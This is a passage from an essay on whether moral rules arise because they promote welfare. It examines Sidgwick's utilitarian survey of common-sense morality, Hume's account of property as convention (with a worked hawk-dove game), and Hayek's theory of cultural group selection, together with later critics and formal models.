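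Sidgwick saw obvious imperfections in the morals of other ages, which the people who lived by them were too used to them to notice, and he inferred that his own society's code was probably faulty too. He also noted that many people believe some things are right but not expedient, so their reasoning from experience conflicts with their moral convictions. This is a difficulty for the view that they are unconscious utilitarians. Sidgwick thought closer study would often remove the conflict, but that nobody could know in advance how often. He concluded that utilitarians had a duty to revise the received rules thoroughly.

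### Chastity and the double standard

Sidgwick's discussion of sexual morality shows how easily someone looking for utility can find it. Common opinion condemned sex outside marriage unusually harshly, although the sex gave immediate pleasure and caused no obvious pain to outweigh it. Sidgwick acknowledged that this looked like an exception to his thesis, but argued that it was some of the best evidence for it. He reasoned that children needed parents in permanent unions, and that men would have much less reason to accept the burdens of marriage if society stopped condemning sex outside it.

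He then considered why people condemned women far more than men. He thought that by ordinary moral standards they should have condemned men more, since the man usually acted more deliberately and persuaded the woman, who often had a better motive than lust. He concluded that only utilitarian principles could explain the double standard. Unfaithful wives, he argued, threatened the existence of the family because they left men unable to feel secure in their affection for their children, whereas unfaithful husbands damaged the family without threatening its existence.

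Mill's account of men's power over women, published five years earlier, suggests another explanation. If men had the most say over the rules and wanted to be sure their heirs were their own, they would have punished women's infidelity and excused their own, whether or not this made people happier on the whole. This also explains why men who slept with other men's wives were treated less severely than the wives, which Sidgwick's explanation does not. Every affair that casts doubt on a child's paternity involves a man as well as a woman, so a society that wanted to protect fathers could have been equally severe with both.

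Sidgwick's calculation also leaves out a large harm. He argued that society had to treat "unchaste women" with contempt and exclude them, because otherwise their conduct would spread to other women. He described this exclusion as a means to an end and did not weigh the women's misery against the benefits he claimed for it. A utilitarian who counts everyone equally might still conclude that the rule did more good than harm, but would first have to estimate the harm to these women.

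Sidgwick could have explained almost any sexual morality in a way that seemed to him to support his thesis. The strictness of the rule fitted because the temptation was strong, and its vagueness fitted because people needed clear guidance only in the central cases. He also took the laxer code of "men of the world", who tolerated a good deal in men, as support, because such men had different beliefs about the consequences.

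Sidgwick defended conventional morality but also questioned it. Orsi, in *Sidgwick and the Morality of Purity*, shows that he looked for a self-evident principle of sexual purity and failed to find one. A principle that counts sex as pure only as a means to having children condemns much of what married couples do, and one that counts it as pure only as an expression of affection condemns loveless marriages, which people thought unhappy but not impure. Derek Parfit therefore read Sidgwick as quietly subversive, while Bernard Williams thought him fairly uncritical. Orsi reconciles the two readings by distinguishing whether an act is wrong in itself from whether society should keep forbidding it. Sidgwick found nothing wrong in sexual pleasure itself, but he supported keeping the prohibition because he expected worse results from relaxing it.

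Sidgwick also cared about women's interests. Skelton recounts that he and his wife Eleanor helped to found Newnham College at Cambridge, and that he was instrumental in getting women permission to attend lectures and sit examinations. If Sidgwick could mistake an advantage to men for a benefit to society, we should be cautious about similar explanations from people with less sympathy or patience.

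### Ross's duties as a rival explanation

Even where Sidgwick describes common opinion accurately, utility may not explain it. Hurka argues in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology* that Sidgwick did not clearly grasp a concept that Ross later introduced, the prima facie duty, a duty that holds other things equal. If you have promised to meet a friend and on the way come upon an accident whose victims you could help, you should help them, but the promise still counts. You should feel some compunction about breaking it, and you may owe your friend something to make up for it. You may break the promise because another duty outweighs it, and we need not suppose that the duty to keep promises rests on utility.

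The two theories differ over how large a gain would justify breaking a promise. Let G be the net good that breaking it would do, counting every effect. A utilitarian would break the promise whenever G is greater than zero. A follower of Ross would break it only if G is greater than w, the weight of the promise. If w is 50, both would break it for a gain of 1,000, and both would keep it if breaking it would do harm. They disagree only when the gain is between 0 and 50. Ted's gain of one unit is in that range, and most people side with Ross there. The exceptions Sidgwick collected mostly involve promises that would do serious harm if kept, so they fit either theory.

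In Hurka's view, Sidgwick often went straight from the premise that people take some account of consequences to the conclusion that they take account of nothing else. Hurka gives cases in which people also consider other things. Sidgwick derived the duty to compensate people we have harmed from the duty to promote happiness. But people think you should help someone you have harmed before a stranger, even if the stranger would gain somewhat more, though not if the stranger's life is at stake. If they understood the duty as Sidgwick did, they would not care which of the two received an equal benefit. They also think you may lie to an invalid for a large benefit but not for a slight one, and they don't think you may push one person in front of a runaway trolley to stop it from killing five.

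Sidgwick could reply that a strong reluctance to break promises is itself useful, because without it people would lose the trust that lets them make agreements. He distinguished between judging an act and judging the disposition behind it, which may do good overall even if it sometimes leads to a harmful act. The reluctance will not disappear just because a philosopher specifies that Ted's gain is exactly one unit. A utilitarian can similarly defend the victim's prior claim to compensation, because people who have to repair the damage they do will take more care.

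This is a good reply, but it changes the thesis. People's verdicts on particular acts would no longer be utilitarian, even unconsciously, and only the habits behind them would be useful. The reply also makes it nearly impossible to tell the two theories apart by asking people what they would do, since both now predict that only large gains will overcome people's reluctance.

Skelton defends Sidgwick differently. On his reading, Sidgwick was at least partly aware that duties can have different weights, and objected mainly that the received rules are unclear in practice. Calling them prima facie duties doesn't make them clearer. Ross gives little guidance on whether we must keep a promise to someone who has since died, or on how to weigh a promise against another kind of duty. He leaves such matters largely to judgement, while Sidgwick at least offered a method for settling them.

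But his method has the same weakness. Hurka points out that Sidgwick thought it hard to compare two of one's own pleasures precisely, and harder to compare the pleasures of different people. If uncertainty counts against Ross, it should also count against utilitarianism. Skelton accepts much of this criticism and doubts that Sidgwick can show that his method is more likely to improve than the method of common sense.

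Partiality towards family and friends raises the same difficulty. Most people think they owe special kindness to those close to them, and don't derive this from anything else. Sidgwick argued that people usually do most for the general happiness by looking after a few people they know. Skelton replies that Sidgwick never conclusively showed this, and that his own doubts about comparing pleasures should have made him less confident.

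Hooker (2000), in *Sidgwick and Common-Sense Morality*, is closer to Hurka on the form of the rules. He argues that commonsense morality seems more appealing if its principles pick out pro tanto considerations, which count for or against an act without settling what to do. He also asks which version of utilitarianism follows from Sidgwick's arguments. Much of Sidgwick's evidence concerns whole classes of exceptions, such as promises obtained by fraud, so it seems to fit rule utilitarianism, which tests rules, at least as well as act utilitarianism, which tests single acts.

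The dispute with Ross matters here mainly because it bears on how commonsense rules arose. Keeping promises might be a basic duty, as Ross thought, and still do a great deal of good, so the claim that commonsense rules tend to promote welfare would survive. But we could no longer infer from the pattern of exceptions that good effects had shaped the rule, because the same pattern would appear if people were weighing several duties against one another.

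### What the agreement could prove

Philosophers also disagree about the purpose of Sidgwick's survey. Hooker finds a coherentist element in it, in which utilitarianism gains support by fitting the moral beliefs people already hold. Skelton (2010), in *Henry Sidgwick’s Moral Epistemology*, denies that commonsense morality has any evidential role in Sidgwick's theory, and reads him as justifying utilitarianism by self-evident principles. The survey could still persuade people who trusted commonsense rules by showing them that their own convictions led towards utilitarianism.

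Neither reading gives us much evidence that the rules do good. If we already trust common sense, its agreement with utility may be a reason to accept utilitarianism. But to know whether the rule against lying makes people happier, we need to find out what lying does, and Sidgwick usually treated the main effects as too obvious to need proof. This is reasonable for lying and promise-breaking, but for chastity it meant relying on the beliefs of the society whose rules he was assessing.

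Sidgwick was also sometimes mistaken about common opinion. He claimed that a "plain man" would say without hesitation that it is wrong to sacrifice someone else's greater happiness for his own. Parfit called this "simply false", and Hurka remarks that Sidgwick had not done an opinion survey.

Even Sidgwick's own reasoning is hard to classify. According to Skelton, Sidgwick came to doubt the Thirty-Nine Articles, the Church of England's statement of doctrine, which fellows of Trinity College had to accept. He did not think commonsense morality could tell him whether to keep his fellowship. He resigned in 1869, having decided that the harm of subscribing dishonestly outweighed the benefit of having people like himself in such posts. Although this sounds like a utilitarian calculation, Hooker reports that Alan Donagan thought the reasoning was in the style of William Whewell, the Cambridge moralist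 whose system of rules Sidgwick had reacted against. Hooker answers that Sidgwick's utilitarianism encouraged people to think in non-utilitarian terms, and that the resignation seems to have been a success by utilitarian standards. If scholars cannot agree on which theory guided a philosopher who wrote about his reasons, they are unlikely to learn which theory guides ordinary people from the exceptions those people make to their rules.

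## Hume: rules as conventions that solve shared problems

Sidgwick looked at the exceptions people make to moral rules and tried to infer how the rules arose. More than a century earlier, Hume had asked more directly how people who care mainly about themselves and their families could have arrived at such rules. His main example, in the section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) titled *Of the origin of justice and property*, was the rule against taking other people's possessions.

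### From limited generosity to property

Hume began with the advantages of living together. People who combine are stronger, become more skilled because each can specialise, and can help one another through bad luck. Conflict over possessions threatens these advantages, because there are never enough possessions and they can pass from one person to another undamaged. By contrast, nobody can take away another person's peace of mind, and a man who injures someone's body doesn't acquire its strength.

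Hume thought that in almost everyone the kind feelings, taken together, outweigh the selfish ones. He observed that most heads of households spend the larger part of their money on their wives and children. But this generosity extends to only a few people, so it does little to keep the peace. Two fathers who each want a field to feed their children may fight over it as hard as two misers would. People's untaught moral feelings don't help either, because they favour the same partiality, as when we blame a man who prefers a stranger to his own family.

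In Hume's view, only self-interest is strong enough to restrain greed, and it can do so once people see where their interest lies. I will keep more of what I have if I leave your goods alone, provided that you leave mine alone, and the same is true for you. When each of us knows this about the other, we both begin to hold back. Hume compared this to two men who row a boat together without having promised each other anything. He thought the agreement could not rest on a promise, because promising is itself a practice that people had to develop.

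The rule gains force gradually, as people repeatedly suffer from breaches of it and become more confident that everyone else has learned the same lesson. Hume believed that languages and money developed in the same way. He also thought the basic rule was so obvious that any parent must impose it to keep peace among the children, so he regarded the lawless "state of nature" as a philosophers' fiction.

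In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume supported this account by considering what happens when conditions change. He pointed out that nobody claims property in air, which is plentiful, and that close friends and married couples largely stop distinguishing between each other's possessions. After a shipwreck, he added, people seize whatever will save them, regardless of who owned it. He also cited Genesis, which describes countries where people owned water but not land, because land was abundant and water was scarce.

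A follower of Ross could explain the shipwreck by saying the duty to save life outweighs the duty to respect property. The wells are harder to explain this way, because where land is plentiful there is no right to land for anything to outweigh. The wells example therefore favours Hume, though he had only a few such cases and chose them himself.

### Single acts and the whole scheme

Hume noticed that a just act may do harm. If an honest man returns a fortune to a miser or a "seditious bigot", the public suffers. The honest man may also ruin himself. Hume still thought the whole system of such acts was enormously beneficial, and that people could not remove the harmful cases without losing the benefits.

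We can see why by imagining a judge who may ignore an owner's title whenever someone else would make better use of the property. He might do good in the miser's case, but every other owner would then have to wonder whether someone else would be judged more deserving of his property. Hume considered a general rule of this kind, which would give the most property to the most virtuous people. He rejected it because merit is hard to judge and everyone overrates his own, so people would never agree on who should have what.

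Hume took the case for equal shares more seriously. He admitted that when we depart from equality we "rob the poor of more satisfaction than we add to the rich", which is a utilitarian argument for redistribution. But he thought equality was impractical. People differ in skill and effort, so equal shares would not last unless officials watched for every new inequality and corrected it, and he expected such officials to become tyrants. He also thought that if they succeeded in suppressing the differences in effort, everyone would be poor.

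Hume concluded that the rules by which people separate their possessions are those that "can best be contrived" to serve society. This is close to the best-rules claim, but his argument doesn't establish it. He compared existing property law with two extreme rivals, and a society could reject both and still tax large inheritances to feed the poor. His stronger argument, about the miser, gives judges and neighbours a good reason to apply whatever settled rule they have without asking who deserves what.

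### The possession game

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Hume gave the first systematic analysis of social conventions, and the topic then received little attention until the philosopher David Lewis revived it. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis developed his definition of convention "along the lines of Hume". *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* explains that he drew on Thomas Schelling's theory of coordination games, in which people succeed by matching one another's choices.

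A convention, in this sense, is a regularity that each person has reason to follow as long as the others do. Driving on the right is an example, and it is also an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour from which no one gains by departing alone. Drivers and rowers can coordinate easily because they all want the same result. Owners and would-be owners want different results, so a model of property has to include some conflict.

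Game theorists often use the hawk–dove game to model this kind of problem. Suppose two people want a good worth 4 units of welfare, and each can either fight or give way. If only one fights, he takes the good. If both give way, they share it. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning the good or suffering injuries that lower his welfare by 6, so each can expect (4 − 6)/2 = −1.

| Your choice | The other fights | The other gives way |
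|---|---|---|
| Fight | −1 | 4 |
| Give way | 0 | 2 |

Let p be the proportion of people who fight. A fighter can expect −p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 5p, and someone who gives way can expect 2(1 − p), or 2 − 2p. The two payoffs are equal when p is two thirds, and each person then averages about 0.67. The mixture is stable, because giving way pays better if the proportion of fighters rises above two thirds, and fighting pays better if it falls below. Everyone would get 2 if they all gave way, but this would not last, since a single fighter would get 4 every time.

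Now suppose that one person always has the good before the other arrives, and that people follow the rule "the possessor keeps it". Possessors are ready to fight and newcomers give way, so no fights occur. A newcomer who broke the rule would get −1 instead of 0, and a possessor who gave way would get 2 instead of 4, so neither has any reason to break it. If everyone is the possessor half the time, each person averages 2, three times as much as before.

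People could arrive at this rule without anyone proposing it. If possessors happen to fight 70 per cent of the time, a newcomer can expect a payoff of 0.5 from fighting and 0.6 from giving way. Newcomers will gradually learn to give way more often, which makes fighting more profitable for possessors, and this will continue until possessors always fight and newcomers always give way. The economist Robert Sugden took up Hume's claim that property developed by such a "slow progression". In *Property*, Sugden (2005) asks whether self-enforcing rules of property could evolve without law among people concerned only with their own interests. Crawford (2022) quotes Sugden's lesson that "a society can be ordered without anyone ordering it" when introducing these ideas to lawyers.

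### Why this rule and not another

If newcomers had been the ones who happened to fight more often, the same process would have led to the opposite rule, "the newcomer takes it". People would again avoid every fight and average 2. The benefits of having a convention therefore explain why people settle on some rule, but not why they settle on this one.

Hume recognised part of this. He wrote that where several rules would be equally beneficial, people choose between them by "the slightest analogies", and he gave first possession as an example. Schlicht (1995), in *Hume's Counterpoint*, finds two explanations of property in Hume's work, one based on its usefulness and the other on how people's imaginations connect owners with things. Hume even compared property rules with superstitions such as a ban on eating pigeon. Someone may eat from one tree but not from another of the same species ten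 paces away, and examining the fruit will not reveal why. He thought the only important difference was that society needs property rules and does not need the superstitions.

The two rules differ more in usefulness when someone has to produce the good than they do in the game, where the good already exists. A farmer would not plant if he expected the next newcomer to take his harvest, so Hume argued that people should keep what their own work produces. Usefulness can therefore explain why a farmer owns his crop much better than it can explain why he owns a meadow that his grandfather happened to reach first.

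Researchers disagree about how well the game explains real ownership. *Being Bourgeois*, a paper on a laboratory version of the game, notes that in theory a rule favouring the newcomer works as well as one favouring the possessor, so the game doesn't explain why respect for possession is so common. The experimenters gave some players their initial claim at random and had others win it in a treasure hunt, which resembled first possession. In experiments of this kind, players coordinated best when the possessor had earned his place, and they never settled on the rule favouring the newcomer. But the players had all grown up with property, so their behaviour is weak evidence about people who had not.

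*Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2022) raises a more serious difficulty for Hume's account. In its models of changing social networks, populations tended towards norms against ownership. When the stakes were low, ownership could be a convention but rarely evolved, and when they were high, it became common but was no longer conventional. The paper concludes that conventional norms of ownership may have begun in some other way. If so, Hume's account may better explain why people keep to rules of property than why they first adopted them.

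### Who gains from the convention

Everyone averages 2 only if everyone is the possessor equally often. Someone who is the possessor in a fraction q of his encounters averages 4q, which ranges from 0 if he never has the good to 4 if he always does. Without any convention he could expect 0.67, so he is worse off under the rule if he is the possessor less than one time in six. He will still follow it, because he would do even worse if he were the only one to fight possessors.

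This seems to contradict Hume's claim that every individual gains from the rules of justice. He could reply that the game leaves out most of the gain. Without secure possession, people would produce very little, so even a labourer who owns nothing may live better where farmers can plant safely and pay him to help with the harvest. This is a good reply if the alternative is no property at all, but it doesn't show that the labourer gains as much as he would from a different rule, such as one that reserved some common land for the poor.

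A convention can thus do a lot of good even though its content is partly arbitrary and it mainly benefits people who already own something. These people also have a strong interest in keeping the convention. A population can even remain stuck with a convention that is worse for everyone than an alternative, because nobody gains by changing alone.

### Smith's objection

Hume also had to explain why people think theft is wrong, and not merely unwise. He thought that people in a small group can all see their interest in keeping the rules. In a large nation, people often lose sight of this interest when they are tempted to break the rules, but they still notice when others wrong them. They also sympathise with strangers who suffer injustice, and the uneasiness they feel is moral disapproval, which they come to apply to their own conduct as well. Parents and politicians strengthen this disapproval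 because they want honest children and peaceful subjects. On Hume's account, people establish the rules out of self-interest and come to approve of them through sympathy with the public interest.

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith admired Hume's explanation of why useful things please us, but he denied that it explained moral approval. In the chapter *Of the Beauty Which the Appearance of Utility Bestows Upon the Characters*, he remarked that if Hume were right, we would praise a man for the same reason we praise a chest of drawers. He thought philosophers overestimated utility because they considered virtue in the abstract. When people see a particular act of cruelty, he argued, they resent it on the victim's behalf before they think about what cruelty does to society.

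Smith gave the example of a soldier who throws away his life to save his officer. Onlookers admire him because he has overcome the strongest of natural feelings and treated his own life as a bystander would. They may admire him more if they later reflect that armies need such men, but most people never think about that. Smith also observed that people admired advanced mathematics long before anyone defended it as useful.

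This describes what people feel more convincingly than Hume's account does, and it fits later evidence. *Ownership and Convention* (2022), the abstract of a talk, mentions earlier psychological research indicating that people do not treat theft as the breach of a mere convention. Hume admitted that people condemn injustice out of habit, without thinking each time of its effects.

But Smith's objection leaves the origin claim standing. People could have established a rule because it kept the peace, and their grandchildren could detest theft without ever having thought about that benefit. Smith used the example of a watch to explain why people still approve only of useful or agreeable qualities. The wheels all help to show the hour, but only the watchmaker intends this. He thought that philosophers who study the mind often confuse what moves people to act with the purpose their actions serve.

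Smith believed that nature had, by design, adjusted our feelings to the needs of society. Anyone who doubts this needs another process to explain why we approve of what is useful, or the agreement would be a coincidence. Hume proposed learning from experience, and Hayek later proposed competition between groups.

Smith's objection weakens one argument for trusting moral feelings. If people's approval of honesty doesn't come from seeing what it achieves, the strength of that approval is not evidence that anyone has seen it. Evidence for trusting the feeling would have to come from whatever process produced it.

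### The sensible knave

In the possession game, a newcomer who breaks the rule has to fight, but a thief who comes at night can take the good without a fight and still benefit from everyone else's respect for his own property. The comparison with rowing also fails here, because a man who stops pulling his oar soon notices the boat turning in circles.

In the conclusion of the *Enquiry*, Hume gave this objection to a "sensible knave", who thinks that honesty is generally the best policy but takes advantage of all the exceptions. Hume admitted that it would be hard to find an answer to satisfy such a man. He replied that most people would be too disgusted by treachery to want the profit, and that an honest person's peace of mind is worth more than anything the knave could buy. He added that knaves who plan to cheat only in moderation tend to give in to a large temptation and lose their reputations.

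That last remark is a version of the reliance claim. A clerk who steals only when he thinks it is safe has to be right every time, and wanting the money can distort his judgment. This gives most people a good reason to keep to the rule. But the strength of that reason depends on how often thieves misjudge, and a cautious enough knave with few opportunities might do well all his life.

The knave also raises a problem within Hume's own theory. Hume held that an act can be virtuous only if human nature supplies some motive for it besides the thought that it is virtuous. Otherwise we would argue in a circle, calling the act virtuous because of its motive and the motive virtuous because of the act. Parents, for example, look after their children out of affection. It is much less clear what other motive someone would have to return the miser's fortune when doing so benefits neither himself nor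 the public.

In *Hume on the Artificial Virtues*, Sayre-McCord (2014) reports that some critics have accused Hume of hiding this difficulty. Marcia Baron thinks he was perpetuating a noble lie, and David Gauthier suspects that he noticed an error in his theory and concealed it. Sayre-McCord argues that Hume's account is consistent and sincere. In either case, the rule against theft can do good, but its benefits to everyone don't give each person a sufficient reason to obey it. A society therefore has to rely partly on the feelings that parents instil and on people's concern for their reputations.

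### Those too weak to resist

Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among us who were so weak that they could never make us feel their resentment. He concluded that we would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but would not be under "any restraint of justice" towards them, and that they could own nothing. We gain from respecting other people's property only because they could otherwise disturb our possession of ours, which these creatures could not do.

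The possession game gives the same result if one party always wins and is never hurt. A weak possessor would lose 6 by resisting, so he gives way, and the strong party gets 4 in every encounter. Under the rule "the possessor keeps it", the strong party would get 4 only when he was the possessor, or 2 on average. He has no interest in adopting the rule, however much the weak party would gain from it.

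Hume thought this was plainly our situation with regard to animals. He wrote that what he called the great superiority of Europeans had tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position towards American Indians, and to abandon justice and even humanity in dealing with them. He added that men in many nations had reduced women to a similar slavery, but he thought women could commonly use their charms to break up the alliance of men that kept them there. Mill took a much less optimistic view a century later.

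A utilitarian has to count the weak creatures' welfare equally, which seriously limits any argument from mutual advantage to good consequences. For example, Mill's slave-owners had a convention of protecting one another's property in slaves, and it served their own interests well.

Hume could answer that justice is only part of morality, and that humane feeling would protect the weak. But he had argued in the *Treatise* that people need rules of property because benevolence towards strangers is too weak to restrain greed. It would be surprising if benevolence became strong enough just when those strangers could not defend themselves. He was more hopeful about trade and travel, and believed that people extend the boundaries of justice as they have more dealings with one another. This would help distant foreigners who have something to exchange, but not animals.

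In *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, Cruise (2020) argues that Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum underestimate Hume when they doubt that he can explain what is wrong with oppression. On Cruise's reading, justice comes from conventions that solve important shared problems in a way that people would approve of from Hume's "general point of view", which requires them to set aside their own interests. Someone who considered slavery from that point of view could condemn it even if the slaves were powerless.

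This reading gives Hume a better standard for judging conventions, but it doesn't give the slave-owners an interest in changing theirs. On Hume's account, people established the rules because it was in their interest.

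## Hayek and cultural group selection: rules that spread because groups using them succeed

Hayek started from Hume's remark that the rules of morality are not conclusions of our reason. He added that most people had disliked the rules and never understood what the rules did for them. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973–1979) and *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), he argued that the rules lasted because groups that kept them outgrew or displaced groups that did not.

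### Between instinct and reason

Hayek believed that human instincts evolved in small roving bands, whose members knew one another and shared aims. These instincts favour solidarity within the band and aggression towards outsiders, so they are a poor guide for people who depend on thousands of strangers. In his view, large societies became possible only when people learned rules about private property, honesty, contract, trade and privacy. Most of these rules are prohibitions, and many forbid people from acting on their instincts.

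Suppose a merchant has grain to sell in a hungry town. His neighbours want him to share it, and he is inclined to do so out of sympathy. If they let him charge a high price instead, merchants elsewhere will learn from the price that the town is short of grain and send more. None of them needs to know who is hungry or why. Hayek thought that learned rules generally do more for the community in this way than most direct acts of altruism. He still wanted people to keep the older feelings of sympathy towards their families and friends. He warned that applying the rules of the family to the whole economy would destroy it, and that applying the rules of the market to families would crush them.

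Hayek also denied that anyone had worked out these rules. Nobody could have known in advance what trade among strangers would lead to, and he thought people learn to reason partly by growing up within a tradition. The "fatal conceit" of his title is the idea that the ability to acquire skills comes from reason. He therefore placed morality "between instinct and reason".

Hayek still had to explain why people would adopt rules that they disliked and didn't understand. He answered that they did so by accident, or for reasons unconnected with the benefits. In a lecture quoted in Steele's *Hayek's Theory of Cultural Group Selection*, he suggested that mystical beliefs kept groups loyal to some practices long enough for selection to act. For example, a clan might believe that its ancestors punish anyone who cheats a foreigner. Foreign traders would come to prefer that clan, which would grow richer,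 feed more children and take in outsiders. The rule would spread even though the clan's members were wrong about why it mattered.

### Population as the measure of success

Hayek measured a group's success by "the comparative increase of population and wealth", and he titled one section of *The Fatal Conceit* "The Calculus of Costs Is a Calculus of Lives". But one can accept the same mechanism without expecting it to favour growth. Hayek said the earliest clear statement of the idea he knew of was by A. M. Carr-Saunders, who wrote in 1922 that groups with advantageous customs prevail over their neighbours. Carr-Saunders, however, stressed customs that restrict population. A clan that limits its numbers may outlast the others on a small island with few fish, while the most fertile clan may take all the land on an empty plain.

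A group's population can grow without its members becoming happier. Sidgwick had already noted that a morality could preserve a community perfectly and still be poor at producing happiness, and Hayek didn't claim otherwise. Caldwell (2000), in *The Emergence of Hayek's Ideas on Cultural Evolution*, quotes Hayek as writing in 1960 that social evolution does not guarantee us more satisfaction than we had before. In *The Fatal Conceit*, Hayek denied even that evolved rules always help the people who follow them to survive, partly because rulers had so often interfered by force. According to the blog Darwinian Conservatism (2013), the economist Viktor Vanberg sees "evolutionary agnosticism" in the book, which seems to contradict Hayek's earlier defence of classical liberalism as an ideal.

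Hayek thought that abandoning the market for socialist morality "would destroy much of present humankind and impoverish much of the rest". If this is true, any utilitarian has a strong reason to keep the rules of property and contract. But the evidence would have to come from economics, particularly from his argument that central planners cannot gather the knowledge that prices convey. Hayek accepted this, writing that economic analysis has to show how rules that emerge spontaneously tend to promote survival. He placed the burden of proof on reformers but thought people could use reason to criticise and reject established rules, cautiously and one part at a time.

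### Knowledge that nobody holds

A practice can contain knowledge that none of its practitioners has. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter varieties of manioc, a starchy root, release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the solids for two more days before baking them.

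Boiling the roots removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so a woman who only boiled them would save a lot of work and see no harm. But her family would still be eating small amounts of cyanide, and might develop goitre or nerve damage years later, when she would have little chance of tracing the illness to her cooking. She would therefore do better to copy her mother's method than to trust her own experiment.

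This example fills a gap in Mill's argument, because people can hardly learn from experience about harm that appears decades later. If families that process manioc thoroughly are healthier, they may raise more children and attract more imitators, and the method can spread without anyone knowing about cyanide. Such selection may take a very long time. The Portuguese took manioc to Africa without the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and centuries later chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem there.

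A moral rule resembles the manioc method if its benefits are also slow and hard to see. Rules about whom people may marry or how to settle a feud may well be like this. But a cook who prepares manioc carefully protects herself and her family, whereas someone who returns a lost purse gives something up to benefit a stranger. People also agree that cyanide poisoning is bad, and a chemist can test whether a method prevents it. Nobody can test a rule of wifely obedience that way, because it may make husbands better off and wives worse off.

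The manioc method could also have spread from household to household within a single village. The case is therefore good evidence that people can inherit useful practices they don't understand, but it gives little support to Hayek's further claim that competition between groups selected our moral rules.

### How groups stay different, and how norms spread

Groups can be selected for their norms only if their norms differ, but marriage, trade and migration tend to make neighbouring groups alike. Hayek said little about what keeps their norms different. Theorists of cultural evolution have since identified several processes that do, and they call the resulting theory cultural group selection.

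One of these processes is conformist learning, in which people are disproportionately likely to copy the most common behaviour around them. Suppose each young villager observes three adults at random and does what most of them do. If 70 per cent of adults share food with unlucky hunters, the chance that at least two of the three do so is about 78 per cent, so about 78 per cent of the next generation will share. In a village where only 30 per cent share, the figure falls to about 22 per cent. The difference between the villages grows, and a few immigrants will not be enough to make them alike.

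Norms that help people coordinate have a similar effect, because a newcomer who keeps to his old village's market day will find nobody to trade with. Villagers may also punish anyone who breaks the local norm, though punishment can sustain harmful norms too. Finally, people use dialect, dress and religion as markers of group membership. If children prefer to learn from adults who speak as their parents do, they will copy fewer of the immigrants' habits.

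Once groups differ, a norm can spread between them in three ways. In one of several farming villages along a river, for example, upstream farmers might leave enough water for those downstream, making the village's total harvest larger.

- Differential survival: the village feeds more children, founds new villages and wins its wars, while less successful villages shrink or break up.
- Imitation: farmers elsewhere notice the full barns and adopt the same rule about water.
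- Migration: families leave villages where people quarrel over water, move to the successful one and learn its customs.

The last two routes are usually faster and depend more directly on what people want. A village attracts migrants only if they expect to live better there than at home, but it can conquer its neighbours even if it makes everyone miserable.

### When a costly norm can spread

The rule about water helps the village, but a farmer who secretly takes more than his share does better than his honest neighbours. Selection between villages therefore favours the rule, while selection within each village works against it, and theorists can calculate which is stronger.

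Let B be the rise in a village's average success if everyone follows the rule instead of nobody, after subtracting what they lose by following it. Let C be how much less successful a follower is than a rule-breaker in the same village. "Success" here means whatever makes a norm more common, such as surviving children, recruits or imitators, rather than happiness.

The remaining quantity is F_ST, the share of the total variation in behaviour that lies between groups. It is 0 if every village has the same proportion of followers, and 1 if everyone follows the rule in some villages and nobody does in the rest. The effect of selection between villages is proportional to B × F_ST, and the opposing effect within them to C × (1 − F_ST). The rule spreads if the first is larger, that is, if

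B/C > (1 − F_ST)/F_ST.

If F_ST is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.99/0.01 = 99, so the benefit must be more than 99 times the cost. If F_ST is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the benefit only has to be more than 9 times the cost.

| Followers in the first village | Followers in the second village | F_ST | Benefit needed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 0.01 | 99 |
| 66% | 34% | about 0.1 | about 9 |
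| 90% | 10% | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Conformity and punishment matter so much to the theory because they increase the differences between groups, and even a moderate increase makes costly norms far easier to sustain. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, trace this kind of condition to the biologist W. D. Hamilton, and note that F_ST, a measure of how much groups differ, is generally much larger for cultural traits than for genes. Someone can therefore doubt that group selection has shaped human genes but accept that it has shaped human customs.

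The formula assumes that the disadvantage of following a norm is the same however many other people follow it, but for many norms it depends on how many do. In the possession game, a newcomer who fights established possessors does worse than one who gives way, so he loses nothing by following the rule. Beheim and Bell extended the mathematics to such cases and found that larger differences between groups can sometimes slow the spread of a beneficial norm. Suppose that most villages have adopted a better measure for grain, but a few still use an old one. If people in those few villages trade mainly with one another, the old measure will work well enough for them to keep it. If they traded more with outsiders, they would have a reason to change.

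Beheim and Bell found a similar effect where people gain by doing different things, as smiths and weavers do. A valley full of smiths can't benefit from specialisation until some of them take up weaving or meet weavers from elsewhere. A high F_ST therefore helps norms that require sacrifice, but it may hold back norms of coordination and exchange. Hayek's rules of property and contract seem to be at least partly norms of coordination and exchange.

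### Free riders

Vanberg objected in 1986 that Hayek had not explained why people would keep following rules that benefit their group but put themselves at a disadvantage. *Was Hayek Right About Group Selection After All?* (Zywicki 2000) quotes Vanberg's argument that people who follow such rules do worse than free riders, who enjoy the group's advantage without helping to produce it. The biologist Richard Dawkins had made the same objection to group selection among animals. He argued that a single selfish rebel in a group of altruists will have more offspring than the others, and that after several generations his descendants will have taken over the group.

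Zywicki replied by drawing on *Unto Others*, a book by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson. They accept that selfish individuals do better within each group, but point out that altruistic groups do better than selfish ones. The outcome depends on which effect is larger, as it does in the formula. Free riding is therefore a serious obstacle to the spread of costly norms, but it doesn't make their spread impossible.

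Zywicki describes an experiment in breeding hens. Farmers had traditionally bred from the hens that laid the most eggs, but some of these hens ranked highest because they bullied their cage-mates into laying fewer. When researchers bred from the most productive cages instead, annual egg production rose by 160 per cent in six generations, and the hens became less aggressive. This shows that selection among groups can be powerful. However, the researchers kept the hens in separate cages and chose which cages would supply the next generation. Human groups exchange members all the time, and no breeder replaces the unsuccessful groups.

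Zywicki's other main example is the business firm, which competes as a team even though each employee is tempted to shirk. Firms control shirking largely through supervision by managers who understand the problem. This makes the firm a poor model for Hayek's theory, in which people follow useful rules without knowing what the rules achieve.

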